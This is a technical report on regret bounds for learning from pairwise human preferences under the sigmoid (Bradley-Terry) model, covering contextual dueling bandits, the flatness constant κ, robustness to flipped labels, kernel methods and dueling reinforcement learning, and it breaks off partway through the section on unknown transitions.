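# Regret Bounds for Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences under Sigmoid Utility Models, and Their Computational Cost

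## The setting: pairwise comparisons, the sigmoid model and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs instead of a hand-written measure of success. Usually, a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. Much of the mathematical theory of this kind of learning comes from the study of "dueling bandits", which predates today's language models. The central quantity in this theory is regret, the total amount by which a learner's choices fall short of the best available ones while it learns what people prefer. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on that amount. Some algorithms with excellent regret bounds contain a step that nobody knows how to carry out in reasonable time, so researchers also have to consider how much computation an algorithm needs.

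### Training on comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to responses people tend to prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses score well, usually with a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The method predates its use on language models, and the main early reference is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games.

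A single record from such a dataset contains little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record holds the question, the two answers and the choice, but not how much better the preferred answer was. The choice also doesn't show that the preferred answer is right, because, as Lambert points out, every response on offer may be wrong and the preferred one just less wrong.

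People can supply such data because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The data is still expensive. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

### A fixed dataset and the online loop

In offline RLHF, the comparisons exist before training starts. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines this setting as one where the fitted model has no influence on the logged data. If the log contains no responses of a certain kind, the reward model has to extrapolate to them, and further training on the same log will not help.

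The online version closes the loop. Each round runs as follows:

1. A prompt arrives, and the learner chooses two responses to it.
2. A person picks one of them, which gives the learner one bit.
3. The learner adds the comparison to its data, updates its estimate of what people like, and enters the next round with a changed policy (a rule, possibly random, that maps each prompt to a response).

Learners differ mostly in how they choose the pair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe the basic version, which draws both responses from the current policy and relies on the policy's randomness to find new ones. Other learners explore deliberately, favoring pairs they are uncertain about. Industrial practice falls between offline and online learning. Developers collect comparisons in batches, retrain, and collect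 more, on the working assumption that the best comparisons involve outputs of the current model or a closely related one. Lambert adds that the need for this is not well documented.

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates a training stage from a deployment stage and measures performance differently in each. During training, only the quality of the final policy matters, so the measure is the gap between that policy and the best one. During deployment, the model answers real users while it gathers feedback, so a poor response is a loss to the user who receives it. Regret is the sum of these losses.

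### Utility and the sigmoid model

To prove anything, one needs an assumption that ties picks to quality. The usual assumption gives every option a hidden number, its utility (many papers write "score" or "reward"), and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two utilities. A link function turns that difference into a probability. In the sigmoid model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model after a paper of 1952, the link is

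σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have utilities 1.2 and 0.8, the difference is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so people prefer the first response about 60 times in 100. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Adding the same constant to both utilities leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in utility. The utility difference equals the logarithm of the odds, so the model also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, then A must beat C nine times out of ten. The model therefore rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

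Real judgments may not follow the sigmoid model exactly. Some annotators are more consistent than others, and Liu and colleagues describe a common correction that multiplies the utility difference by a reliability factor for each person. In the data, a more consistent judge looks the same as a larger utility gap, so one unit of utility is defined as the gap at which the higher-utility option wins 73 percent of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns that when attention varies from one query to the next, a Bradley-Terry fit can even reverse the underlying ranking. A regret proof that assumes the sigmoid model is exact does not cover this case.

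If every prompt and response had its own unrelated utility, nothing learned from one prompt would carry over to another. Many proofs therefore assume linear utility,

u(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ,

where x is the prompt, a is the response, φ(x, a) is a known list of d numbers describing the two together, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. In a toy case with d = 2 and θ = (1, 0.5), responses with features (1.0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6) have the utilities 1.2 and 0.8 used above. For a language model, Li and colleagues suggest removing the last layer of a pretrained network and using what remains as φ, in which case θ plays the part of the missing layer. The dimension d is then 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues.

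Under this assumption, learning from comparisons becomes logistic regression on feature differences, here (0.5, −0.2). The standard estimate of θ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed picks most probable. Developers often train the whole network, including the features, so the linear model simplifies what they do.

### One decision or many

The contextual dueling bandit is the single-step form of the problem. In each round the learner sees a context, chooses two actions and observes one comparison between them, called a duel. For a language model, the context is the prompt and each action is a whole response. The learner's choices in one round do not affect the next prompt.

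A robot or a game-playing agent does not fit this setting, because each move changes the situation it faces next. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) set up the problem for this case in *Dueling RL*. The learner picks two policies and runs each for H steps, and a person compares the two trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its utility is again linear in known features, and the utility of a policy is the average utility of the trajectories it produces.

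The learner now gets one bit of feedback for 2H decisions, and it may not know in advance how actions change states. Pacchiano and colleagues also let features describe a whole trajectory, such as whether a robot spilled anything at any point. The best policy may then depend on earlier states and actions, which makes the set of candidate policies enormous. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use the more conventional setting, where a trajectory's utility is the sum of its rewards at each step, each between 0 and 1.

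### Regret

Suppose the best possible response to a prompt has utility 1.5 and the learner shows the pair with utilities 1.2 and 0.8. The two responses fall short by 0.3 and 0.7, and the regret of the round is the average, 0.5. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = sum over rounds of [ u(best) − ( u(first option) + u(second option) ) / 2 ],

where "best" refers to the best fixed policy. The learner never observes this number. It exists only in the analysis.

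Averaging the shortfalls of the two options is a convention. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, also list strong regret, which counts only the shortfall of the worse option, and weak regret, which counts only that of the better one. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) use the average in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* and note that weak regret never exceeds it. Wu and Sun add the two shortfalls without halving, so their regret is twice the one defined here.

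Because regret is averaged over the two options in a pair, the only pair with zero regret is the best option against itself, unless two options tie for best. A person's answer to that comparison is a coin toss, which gives the learner no information. Informative comparisons therefore add regret, and a good learner incurs it early and then less and less.

An algorithm is no-regret if its total regret grows more slowly than T, though the total may still grow forever. The typical target is regret of about √T, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 over a million (0.001 per round). By comparison, a learner that settles on a policy 0.05 below the best accumulates regret of 500 over the first 10,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million. Theorists write Õ(√T) for an upper bound that leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the √T figures here only illustrate the growth rate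 and shouldn't be used to predict a particular system's regret. The guarantee may hold on average or with a stated high probability.

Sample complexity, unlike regret, is the number of comparisons a learner needs before it can output one good policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that it counts every comparison equally, however bad the options. A regret bound easily gives a bound on sample complexity. If prompts come from a fixed distribution and we draw one policy at random from all those the learner played, the expected shortfall of that policy is Regret(T)/T. With regret √T, a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, so a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

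Going the other way, from a search guarantee to a regret bound, loses more. Suppose a procedure needs 1/ε² comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best, incurs regret of 1 per round while it searches, and then sticks to the policy it found. Over 10,000 rounds, the best ε is about 0.06 and gives a total regret of almost 900, against 100 for the learner with √T regret. The penalty disappears only where the search can identify the exact best policy quickly, because sticking to that policy adds no regret.

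### Regret in utility and regret in preference probability

One can also measure losses in probabilities, by replacing each utility shortfall with the probability that the best policy would win the comparison, minus one half. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define regret this way because their survey covers models that have no utilities.

Under the sigmoid model with bounded utilities the choice hardly matters, as Pacchiano and colleagues prove in two short claims. Claim 1 is that the same policy is best under both definitions. Because σ is increasing, the policy with the highest utility also has the highest chance of winning against any given opponent. Claim 2 bounds one regret by the other:

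(utility regret) / (2(e + 1)) ≤ (preference regret) ≤ (utility regret) / 2.

The ratio of preference regret to utility regret therefore lies between about 0.134 and 0.5. The proof handles one shortfall x at a time, with x between 0 and 1, and starts from the identity

σ(x) − 1/2 = (e^x − 1) / (2(e^x + 1)).

The lower bound holds because e^x − 1 is at least x and e^x + 1 is at most e + 1. The upper bound holds because e^x − 1 is less than 2x and the denominator is at least 4. Summing over both options and all rounds gives the claim.

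If the best available utility is 1.2, the pair with utilities 1.2 and 0.8 has utility regret 0.2 and preference regret of about 0.049, a ratio close to one quarter. The constants in Claim 2 are loose. Because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4 and the curve flattens as x grows, the ratio stays between 0.231 and 0.25 for shortfalls up to 1. For shortfalls up to R, the lower constant is (σ(R) − 1/2)/R, which is about 0.05 at R = 10. The ratio of utility regret to preference regret can therefore grow only roughly in proportion to R.

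Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy beats another as σ applied to the difference in their average utilities. When policies produce varying trajectories, this probability can differ from the actual frequency of wins, which is an average of the σ values for individual pairs of trajectories.

### The flatness constant κ

Converting one regret into the other is cheap. Estimating utilities from picks can be very expensive, because the sigmoid curve is nearly flat at its ends. The flatness constant κ measures this. It is the largest value of 1/σ'(z) over the utility differences z that can occur, where σ'(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the curve. For differences up to R a line of algebra gives

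κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

| Largest utility difference R | Chance that the better option wins | Slope of σ at R | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Papers express R in terms of other quantities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues let utilities range from −5 to 5, which makes R = 10 and κ more than 22,000. Li and colleagues bound the length of the feature vector by L and that of θ by B, so R is at most 2BL. For Wu and Sun, R is the number of steps H, so κ already reaches 22,000 in a ten-step task. Rescaling the utility of a whole trajectory to lie between 0 and 1 would reduce κ to about 5, but it would also change the assumption about people, who would then prefer the best possible trajectory to the worst only 73 percent of the time.

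A comparison with a nearly certain outcome reveals almost nothing about the size of the utility gap. An option that is better by 5 loses about 7 comparisons in 1,000, and one that is better by 6 loses between 2 and 3, so telling these cases apart requires counting rare upsets. Gaps of 0 and 1, by contrast, produce win rates of 50 and 73 percent, which a few dozen comparisons will usually separate. Liu and colleagues formalize this using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown parameter. The Fisher information in a comparison contains the factor σ(1 − σ), which approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 17 comparisons if the gap is 0.4, about 600 if it is 5, and about 88,000 if it is 10.

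A lopsided comparison quickly shows which of its two options is better, but it is a poor way to rank options by how they do against a common opponent. Suppose two good responses have utilities 6 and 5, and each is compared with a poor response of utility 0. They win 99.75 and 99.33 percent of the time, so the learner needs many comparisons to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue for this reason that drawing the second response from a weak reference model is bound to work badly. They add that large utility gaps are common in practice, for instance on questions with a single correct answer.

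κ describes the worst pair a learner could choose, but a learner that mostly compares options of nearly equal utility may rarely choose such a pair. If a proof can use this fact, κ multiplies only a smaller term in the regret bound rather than the whole bound.

### Regret, queries and computation

Wu and Sun want an algorithm that has low regret, makes few queries to humans and needs little computation. An algorithm can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

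A learner can incur regret without making a query, because it can act without asking for feedback. In Wu and Sun's setting, the learner runs two policies in every round and then decides whether the comparison is worth asking a person about. Regret accumulates whether or not it asks, while the query count includes only the rounds in which it does. Human answers are scarce enough to justify counting queries separately. The training data of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, included only about 30,000 instances of human feedback.

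Computation is the work needed to choose each pair and to update after each answer. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if this work is polynomial in quantities such as d, H and T. Fitting θ is usually not difficult. Under the sigmoid model with linear utility, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, and standard methods find one in polynomial time. Choosing what to compare is harder because several algorithms with good regret bounds search over pairs of policies, and a task with only 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4^20 deterministic policies, more than a trillion. Some analyses assume an oracle for such a step, which is a subroutine the algorithm may call even if no fast implementation is known.

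Saha, Theobald and Efroni say in *Dueling in the Dark* that existing algorithms for sigmoid preferences often lack guarantees or have intractable steps that limit them to small problems. Wu and Sun say that the earlier multi-step algorithms with sublinear regret are computationally intractable even when the states and actions fit in a finite table.

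## Regret proofs for single-step choices with linear utility

For the contextual dueling bandit with utility φ(x, a)·θ, most regret proofs use the same argument to get a bound of Õ(κd√T). They show that a round can have high regret only if the learner is still unsure how the two options compare, and that comparing them reduces this uncertainty. Since θ has only d unknown entries, the uncertainty eventually becomes small. The proof below uses the rule for choosing pairs from Saha's *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021) and the estimation argument from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* by Di, He and Gu (2024).

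### From comparisons to a confidence set

Let z_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in round i. Let o_i be the answer, 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. Under the sigmoid model, the chance of a 1 is σ(z_i·θ). The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ solves

Σ [ o_i − σ(z_i·θ̂) ] z_i = 0,

where the sum runs over all past rounds. At the solution, the wins that θ̂ predicts balance the wins that people reported, feature by feature.

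How far θ̂ can be from θ depends on which comparisons the learner has made. The matrix

V = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ

keeps track of them. The constant λ is small and positive, and makes V invertible from the first round. The uncertainty about a feature difference z is

w(z) = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z ).

If the learner has compared n pairs that differ by one unit in a single feature, w for that difference is about 1/√n. It is about 0.1 after a hundred such comparisons and 0.01 after ten thousand. For a feature that has never differed between the two options, w stays at its starting value of 1/√λ.

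The proof then shows that, with high probability, the following holds for every z and in every round:

|z·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ β w(z), with β of order κ√(d log T).

The parameter values that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is long in directions the learner has rarely compared and short in the others.

The factor κ enters because the answers carry information about probabilities, while the analysis needs utilities. By the mean value theorem, σ(z_i·θ̂) − σ(z_i·θ) equals s_i times z_i·(θ̂ − θ), where s_i is the slope of the sigmoid somewhere between the two points. Substituting this into the likelihood equation gives

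( Σ s_i z_i z_iᵀ )(θ̂ − θ) = Σ [ o_i − σ(z_i·θ) ] z_i.

The right-hand side is noise, because each bracket has mean zero. Measured against V, its length is of order √(d log T), even though earlier answers influence which pairs the learner picks later. On the left-hand side, the proof replaces every slope s_i with the smallest possible slope, 1/κ. Apart from a small correction for λ, the matrix is then at least V/κ, and inverting it multiplies the noise by κ. For example, an error of 0.001 in a preference probability corresponds to a utility error of 0.004 if the two options are equally good, but about 0.15 if their utilities differ by 5.

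### Choosing the pair

Saha explains that an ordinary bandit algorithm fails here if its reward is the probability of winning. The pair with the highest probability of a win is the best option against the worst one, so the algorithm would learn to show that pair forever, and its regret would grow in proportion to T.

Saha's first algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), works differently:

1. Discard every option whose estimated utility is below that of some other option by more than β w(z), where z is the feature difference between the two.
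2. Among the remaining candidates, show the pair with the largest w(z).

Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have estimated utilities 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3. D trails A by 0.9, which is more than the pair's margin β w(z) of 0.6, so the learner eliminates D. The margins for the other pairs are 0.2 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C. Each is larger than the gap between the pair's estimated utilities, so any of the three could be the best and all of them stay. The learner then shows A and C, the pair with the largest margin.

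If the confidence set is correct, the best option always survives the first step. Any other survivor trails it by at most β w in the estimate, and the estimate is off by at most another β w, so the true shortfall is at most 2β w. The learner shows the most uncertain pair among the survivors, so this w is no larger than the one for the pair on display. Hence

regret in round t ≤ 2β w(z_t).

Di and colleagues use optimism instead. They choose the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated utilities plus β w(z), which removes the 2 from this inequality.

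### Adding up the uncertainties

The last step bounds the sum of w(z_t) over all rounds. It relies on the elliptical potential lemma, which holds for any sequence of vectors z_t of length at most L:

Σ min(1, w(z_t)²) ≤ 2d log( 1 + TL²/(dλ) ).

The proof tracks the determinant of V, which grows as the confidence ellipsoid shrinks. Each comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + w(z_t)². The determinant can't exceed (λ + TL²/d)^d, because T vectors of length at most L add at most TL² to the sum of the eigenvalues, and their product, the determinant, is largest for a given sum when they are equal. The logarithms of the factors 1 + w(z_t)² therefore sum to at most d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)), and the lemma follows because min(1, u) ≤ 2 log(1 + u).

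The lemma bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound of order √(dT) on the sum of the uncertainties. For example, suppose the learner spreads its T comparisons evenly over d separate directions, so that each direction gets T/d of them. The n-th comparison in a direction has uncertainty 1/√n, so the uncertainties in each direction add up to about 2√(T/d), and the total over all d directions is about 2√(dT). For d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is about 63 per direction and 630 in all.

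Multiplying by β gives κ√d · √(dT), or κd√T up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the size of the confidence set and the other from the number of directions to explore.

### Saha's bounds

In Saha's setting, K options arrive in each round, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Feature vectors and θ have length at most 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. MaxInP first shows t₀ random pairs, enough for V to cover every direction. With probability at least 1 − 2δ its regret is then at most

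t₀ + κ √( (d/2) log(1 + 2T/d) + log(1/δ) ) · √( 2dT log((4t₀ + T)/d) ).

Saha uses κ for the smallest slope, so the factor appears as 1/κ, and the headline result of Õ(d√T) leaves it out. This is reasonable when utilities stay between 0 and 1, because 1/κ is then at most about 57, even allowing for estimates up to 1 away from θ.

The theorem establishes the rate at which regret grows, but its formula is far too pessimistic to predict actual regret. With d = 10 and κ = 57, the formula drops below the trivial bound of 1 per round only after roughly 100 million rounds, whereas in Saha's simulations with ten features, MaxInP beat several older algorithms within 1,500 rounds.

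The random phase needs varied options, because no value of t₀ is large enough if some feature never differs between them. Even in the best case, t₀ grows like d³, because features of length at most 1 can't vary much in all d directions at once. Di and colleagues use the λI term in V to avoid the random phase. For logistic bandits that show one option at a time and receive a yes or no, *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) removes this type of diversity condition while keeping the lower rate of √(dT).

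Saha's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, achieves that lower rate for comparisons when there are few options. It sorts comparisons into about log T stages, each with its own target precision. Within a stage, it picks pairs by their uncertainty alone, without using that stage's answers, so the answers are independent. This allows narrower confidence intervals, with √(log K) in place of √d, and the bound becomes Õ(κ√(dT log K)). But the random phase now also grows with κ⁴, and for ten features it exceeds ten million rounds even if κ is only 5. Saha reports that MaxInP often works better in practice.

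For comparison, Saha proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT) for K options. The proof uses a learner that receives numerical ratings with Gumbel noise. The difference between two such noise terms follows the sigmoid curve exactly, so checking which of two ratings is higher gives a valid comparison. A dueling algorithm that beat this bound would therefore also beat it on the rating problem, which earlier work had shown to be impossible.

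The limit rises to order d√T when the options fill a ball in d dimensions, and MaxInP matches this in both d and T. Di and colleagues prove this limit for a linear link function and attribute the sigmoid case to a 2024 paper by Li, Zhao and Gu. The two limits are compatible because √(dT log K) is itself of order d√T when there are 2^d options. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020), an earlier version of Saha's paper, accordingly reports that the stagewise algorithm has the advantage when there are far fewer than 2^d options.

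### Why κ matters less near the best options

The standard proof uses the sigmoid's smallest slope in every round, but that slope occurs only at the largest utility difference, and a learner with low regret rarely shows such lopsided pairs. The utility difference between two options is at most the sum of their shortfalls from the best option, so if both are nearly optimal, the difference is close to zero and the slope is close to 1/4. At a difference of 0.5, the slope is still 0.235. A learner with low regret therefore gets informative comparisons, which help it continue to choose well.

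Di and colleagues use this in a version of their algorithm for the sigmoid link. After choosing a pair, the algorithm computes the largest utility difference still compatible with the data and takes the slope there, which is a safe underestimate of the true slope. It then weights the comparison by this slope when it updates the matrix V. The size of the resulting confidence set no longer depends on κ. In the regret analysis, 1/slope is about 4 in most rounds, and the total excess over 4 is at most proportional to the regret itself, plus a smaller term. The regret therefore appears on both sides of an inequality, and solving for it gives

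Õ( dB^1.5 √T + d²B²(κ² + κB) ).

Here B is an upper bound on the length of θ, so utility differences can reach 2B. For B = 5, κ is about 22,000, while B^1.5 is about 11. Di and colleagues describe this as the first result for contextual dueling bandits in which the term that grows with T depends polynomially, not exponentially, on B.

The second term comes from the early rounds, when the learner may still compare a very good option with a very bad one. Apart from logarithmic factors, it doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10 and B = 5, the new bound becomes smaller than κd√T only after about 30 trillion rounds. With B = 1, this takes about 10,000 rounds, but κ is then below 10, so there is little to gain. A larger B therefore makes the improvement larger but also delays it.

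### Flipped labels

Di and colleagues designed their algorithm for a harder problem, in which an adversary sees the pair and the person's true answer and may flip that answer in up to C rounds.

A false answer does the most damage in a direction the learner has hardly explored, because a single comparison there moves the estimate a long way. The algorithm therefore gives each comparison the weight min(1, α/w(z)) in the likelihood. This caps the shift that any one answer can cause, and setting α in proportion to √d/C keeps the combined effect of all C flips no larger than that of ordinary noise. For a general link function, the regret is

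Õ( κd√T + κdC ).

Di and colleagues add the two shortfalls, while this report averages them. Their regret is therefore twice as large, a constant factor that Õ hides. About √T flipped answers leave the order of the bound unchanged, which is 100 in 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent.

The linear growth in C is unavoidable. Suppose one of d options is better than the rest, which are all equal, and the adversary replaces the first C answers about the good option with coin tosses. The learner must then try each option about C times before it can find the good one, so its regret is of order dC. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 20 to 200 flipped answers, the algorithm's regret also grew linearly with C.

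In the sigmoid version, the term for flipped labels is κdBC, so κ remains. The adversary can save its flips for rounds in which the slope is smallest, where they hurt the algorithm most. In both versions, the learner also needs to know C or an upper bound on it. If the true number of flips is higher than the learner assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Kernels and other nonlinear utilities

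*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two options are. The model is still linear, but in a list of features that may be infinitely long, so the bound depends on the maximum information gain Γ(T) instead of d. Γ(T) measures how much T comparisons can reveal about the utility. It is of order d log T for ordinary linear utility, a power of log T for very smooth utilities, and a power of T for rougher ones.

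Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate options and works in a few long rounds. For T = 10,000, the first three contain 100, 1,000 and about 3,160 comparisons. Throughout a round, the learner shows the most uncertain pair of candidates and ignores the answers. At the end it fits the utility and removes every option that is very likely to lose to some other candidate more than half the time. After the first round, every remaining pair has win probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. The slope is then at least 3/16, and the proof can use 6 in place of κ from there on. The regret is

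Õ( √( Γ(T) · T · log|X| ) ),

where |X| is the number of options. The best earlier bound, by Pásztor and colleagues (2024), was Õ(κ²Γ(T)√T). Kayal and colleagues measure regret in preference probability. Converting it to utility costs little, because after the first round the utility regret is at most about 4.4 times as large, and the first round adds at most √T times the largest utility difference.

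As in Di and colleagues' result, the early phase still depends on κ. The theorem applies only once T is large enough for the first round to narrow the win probabilities to that range. This minimum T grows roughly as κ⁴, which is more than 10^17 comparisons for utilities between −5 and 5. The method also removes bad options permanently, so it assumes that the same options are available in every round. It does not directly cover a language model that receives a new prompt each time.

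Other researchers drop linearity. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, estimate the utility with a neural network and still prove that regret grows more slowly than T. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) reduces the factor κ in their bound to √κ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, allow any known class of utility functions that contains the true one. Their learner shows the option that looks best under the current fit and a second that combines high estimated utility with high uncertainty about the gap between the two. The number of rounds with large estimation errors may be exponential in the range of utilities, but it grows only logarithmically with T, so the part of the regret that grows as a power of T depends only polynomially on that range.

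### Assumptions and work per round

The linear proofs assume that the learner knows the feature map φ, that some θ gives the true utilities exactly, and that people answer according to the assumed link function. They also require bounds on the lengths of θ and the features, which the learner needs to compute β. If the linear model is wrong, the true utilities may lie outside the confidence set, and the learner can discard the best response. Its regret may then grow in proportion to T.

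In each round the learner has to refit θ̂ and choose a pair. A single fit is easy, but the dataset keeps growing. Over a million rounds, the fits would process about 500 billion records even if each needed only one pass over the data. One solution is to refit less often. Kayal and colleagues fit once per round of their algorithm, or about six times in a million comparisons. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026), which still uses Saha's rule for choosing pairs, refits only when the determinant of V has grown enough. By the argument behind the potential lemma, the determinant can double only about d log T times. Other methods update the estimate after every answer, using a constant amount of computation each time.

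Searching for a pair takes little computation when there are few options. Di and colleagues put the search at order k²d² operations per round for k options and d features. That is about 26,000 operations for the 32 options and 5 features in their simulations. For 100 candidate responses and 4,096 features, it is about 170 billion, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second.

A learner choosing among all possible texts can't check each one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. For large action sets, Di and colleagues assume an oracle that finds the best pair, and they note that almost all work on linear bandits with infinitely many actions implicitly does the same. A developer could instead sample 100 responses from the model and search only those. The theorem would then bound regret relative to the best of the 100 samples, so it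 wouldn't guarantee finding a better response that the model rarely produces.

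## Regret proofs for multi-step tasks, and the steps with no known efficient method

In a multi-step task, the learner chooses two policies and a person compares the trajectories they produce. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the regret proof for single-step choices still works if each policy counts as one option. The regret bound changes little, but the computation becomes much harder, because a learner can check 100 responses one by one but not 10^60 policies.

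### Policies as options

As before, a trajectory τ has utility φ(τ)·θ, and the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is the sigmoid of their utility difference. The feature vector φ(τ) has length at most L, and θ has length at most B. (Pacchiano and colleagues write B and W for these two limits.) A policy π has feature vector φ(π), the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces, and utility φ(π)·θ.

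In the simplest case, features are additive, so φ(τ) is a sum of one feature vector per step. When a feature describes a whole trajectory, such as whether a robot spilled anything, the best action can depend on the past, because moving slowly no longer helps once the robot has spilled something. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), in which people grade one trajectory on a scale instead of comparing two, allows history-dependent policies for the same reason.

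### The algorithm

Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can then compute φ(π) without running π. In every round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty λ on its length. If θ̂ is longer than B, replace it with a vector θᴸ of length at most B that predicts nearly the same wins.
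2. Keep every policy π that satisfies (φ(π) − φ(π′))·θᴸ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ≥ 0 for every other policy π′.
3. From the policies that remain, choose the two, π₁ and π₂, with the largest ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖.
4. Run each policy once, ask the person which trajectory is better, and record the answer.

Here ‖z‖ = √(zᵀV̄⁻¹z). The matrix V̄ is a multiple of the identity plus the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs of policies run so far, where z in the sum is each pair's expected feature difference. The algorithm is therefore Saha's MaxInP with policies as the options.

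The replacement in step 1 is needed because κ limits the flatness of the sigmoid only for parameters of length at most B. With z_i as the observed feature difference in round i, let

g(θ) = Σ σ(z_i·θ) z_i + λθ.

Apart from the penalty, g(θ) lists the wins that θ predicts, feature by feature. The vector θᴸ is the one of length at most B for which g(θᴸ) is closest to g(θ̂). With high probability, the true θ then lies within 2κρ of θᴸ, where

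ρ = √λ·B + √( log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + TL/(κλd)) ).

This distance is measured with a matrix V built from the observed differences z_i.

### The bound for known transitions

Regret depends on the average features of a policy, but the person judges one trajectory from each policy, which may be unusual. The proof therefore has to relate V, which contains the differences the person saw, to V̄, which contains the expected ones. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V̄ is at most 2V plus a multiple of the identity of order L²d log T. This adds a term to the margin:

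γ = 2κρ + α, with α = 20BL√( d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ) ).

As with MaxInP, the best option always survives, and the regret of a round is at most 2γ times the norm for the chosen pair. Summing over the rounds gives Theorem 1. With high probability, the regret is at most

(4κρ + 2α) · √( 2dT log(1 + TL/(κd)) ).

The square root is the total uncertainty over T rounds. The term 4κρ comes from estimating θ through a sigmoid that may be nearly flat, and 2α comes from judging policies by single trajectories. Together they give a bound of Õ(κd√T), as in the single-step case. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, and it depends on the number of steps H only through L and κ. If features are additive and each step contributes a vector of length at most 1, L can be as large as H.

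Two details affect the constants but not the √T rate. Pacchiano and colleagues define κ for utility differences up to BL, but two trajectories can differ by 2BL. Covering the whole range roughly squares κ when κ is large. In the appendix, the proof that the best policy survives uses a margin of 4κρ + α, while the algorithm uses 2κρ + α, so the 4 in the theorem should probably be as large as 8.

As in the single-step case, the formula is too loose to predict actual regret. With d = 10, utility differences of at most 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, it drops below the trivial bound of 1 per round only after about 200 million rounds.

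### The bound for unknown transitions

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it estimates them by counting. Its estimate of φ(π) may then be wrong, so the algorithm adds a bonus for each state and action that the policy is likely to visit. After N visits to a pair of state and action, the bonus is

min( 2η, 4η√(U/N) ), with U = H log(|S||A|) + log(6 log N/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and η is proportional to BL. The bonus of a policy is the expected sum of these terms along its trajectory under the estimated transitions. The learner adds it to the margin in step 2, which protects policies that lead through unfamiliar states. It also adds it to the quantity it maximizes in step 3, which sends the learner to those states. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bonus starts to fall only after about 150 visits.

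Theorem 2 gives the regret, with B and L treated as constants:

Õ( κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^1.5 |S|√(|A|dT) ).

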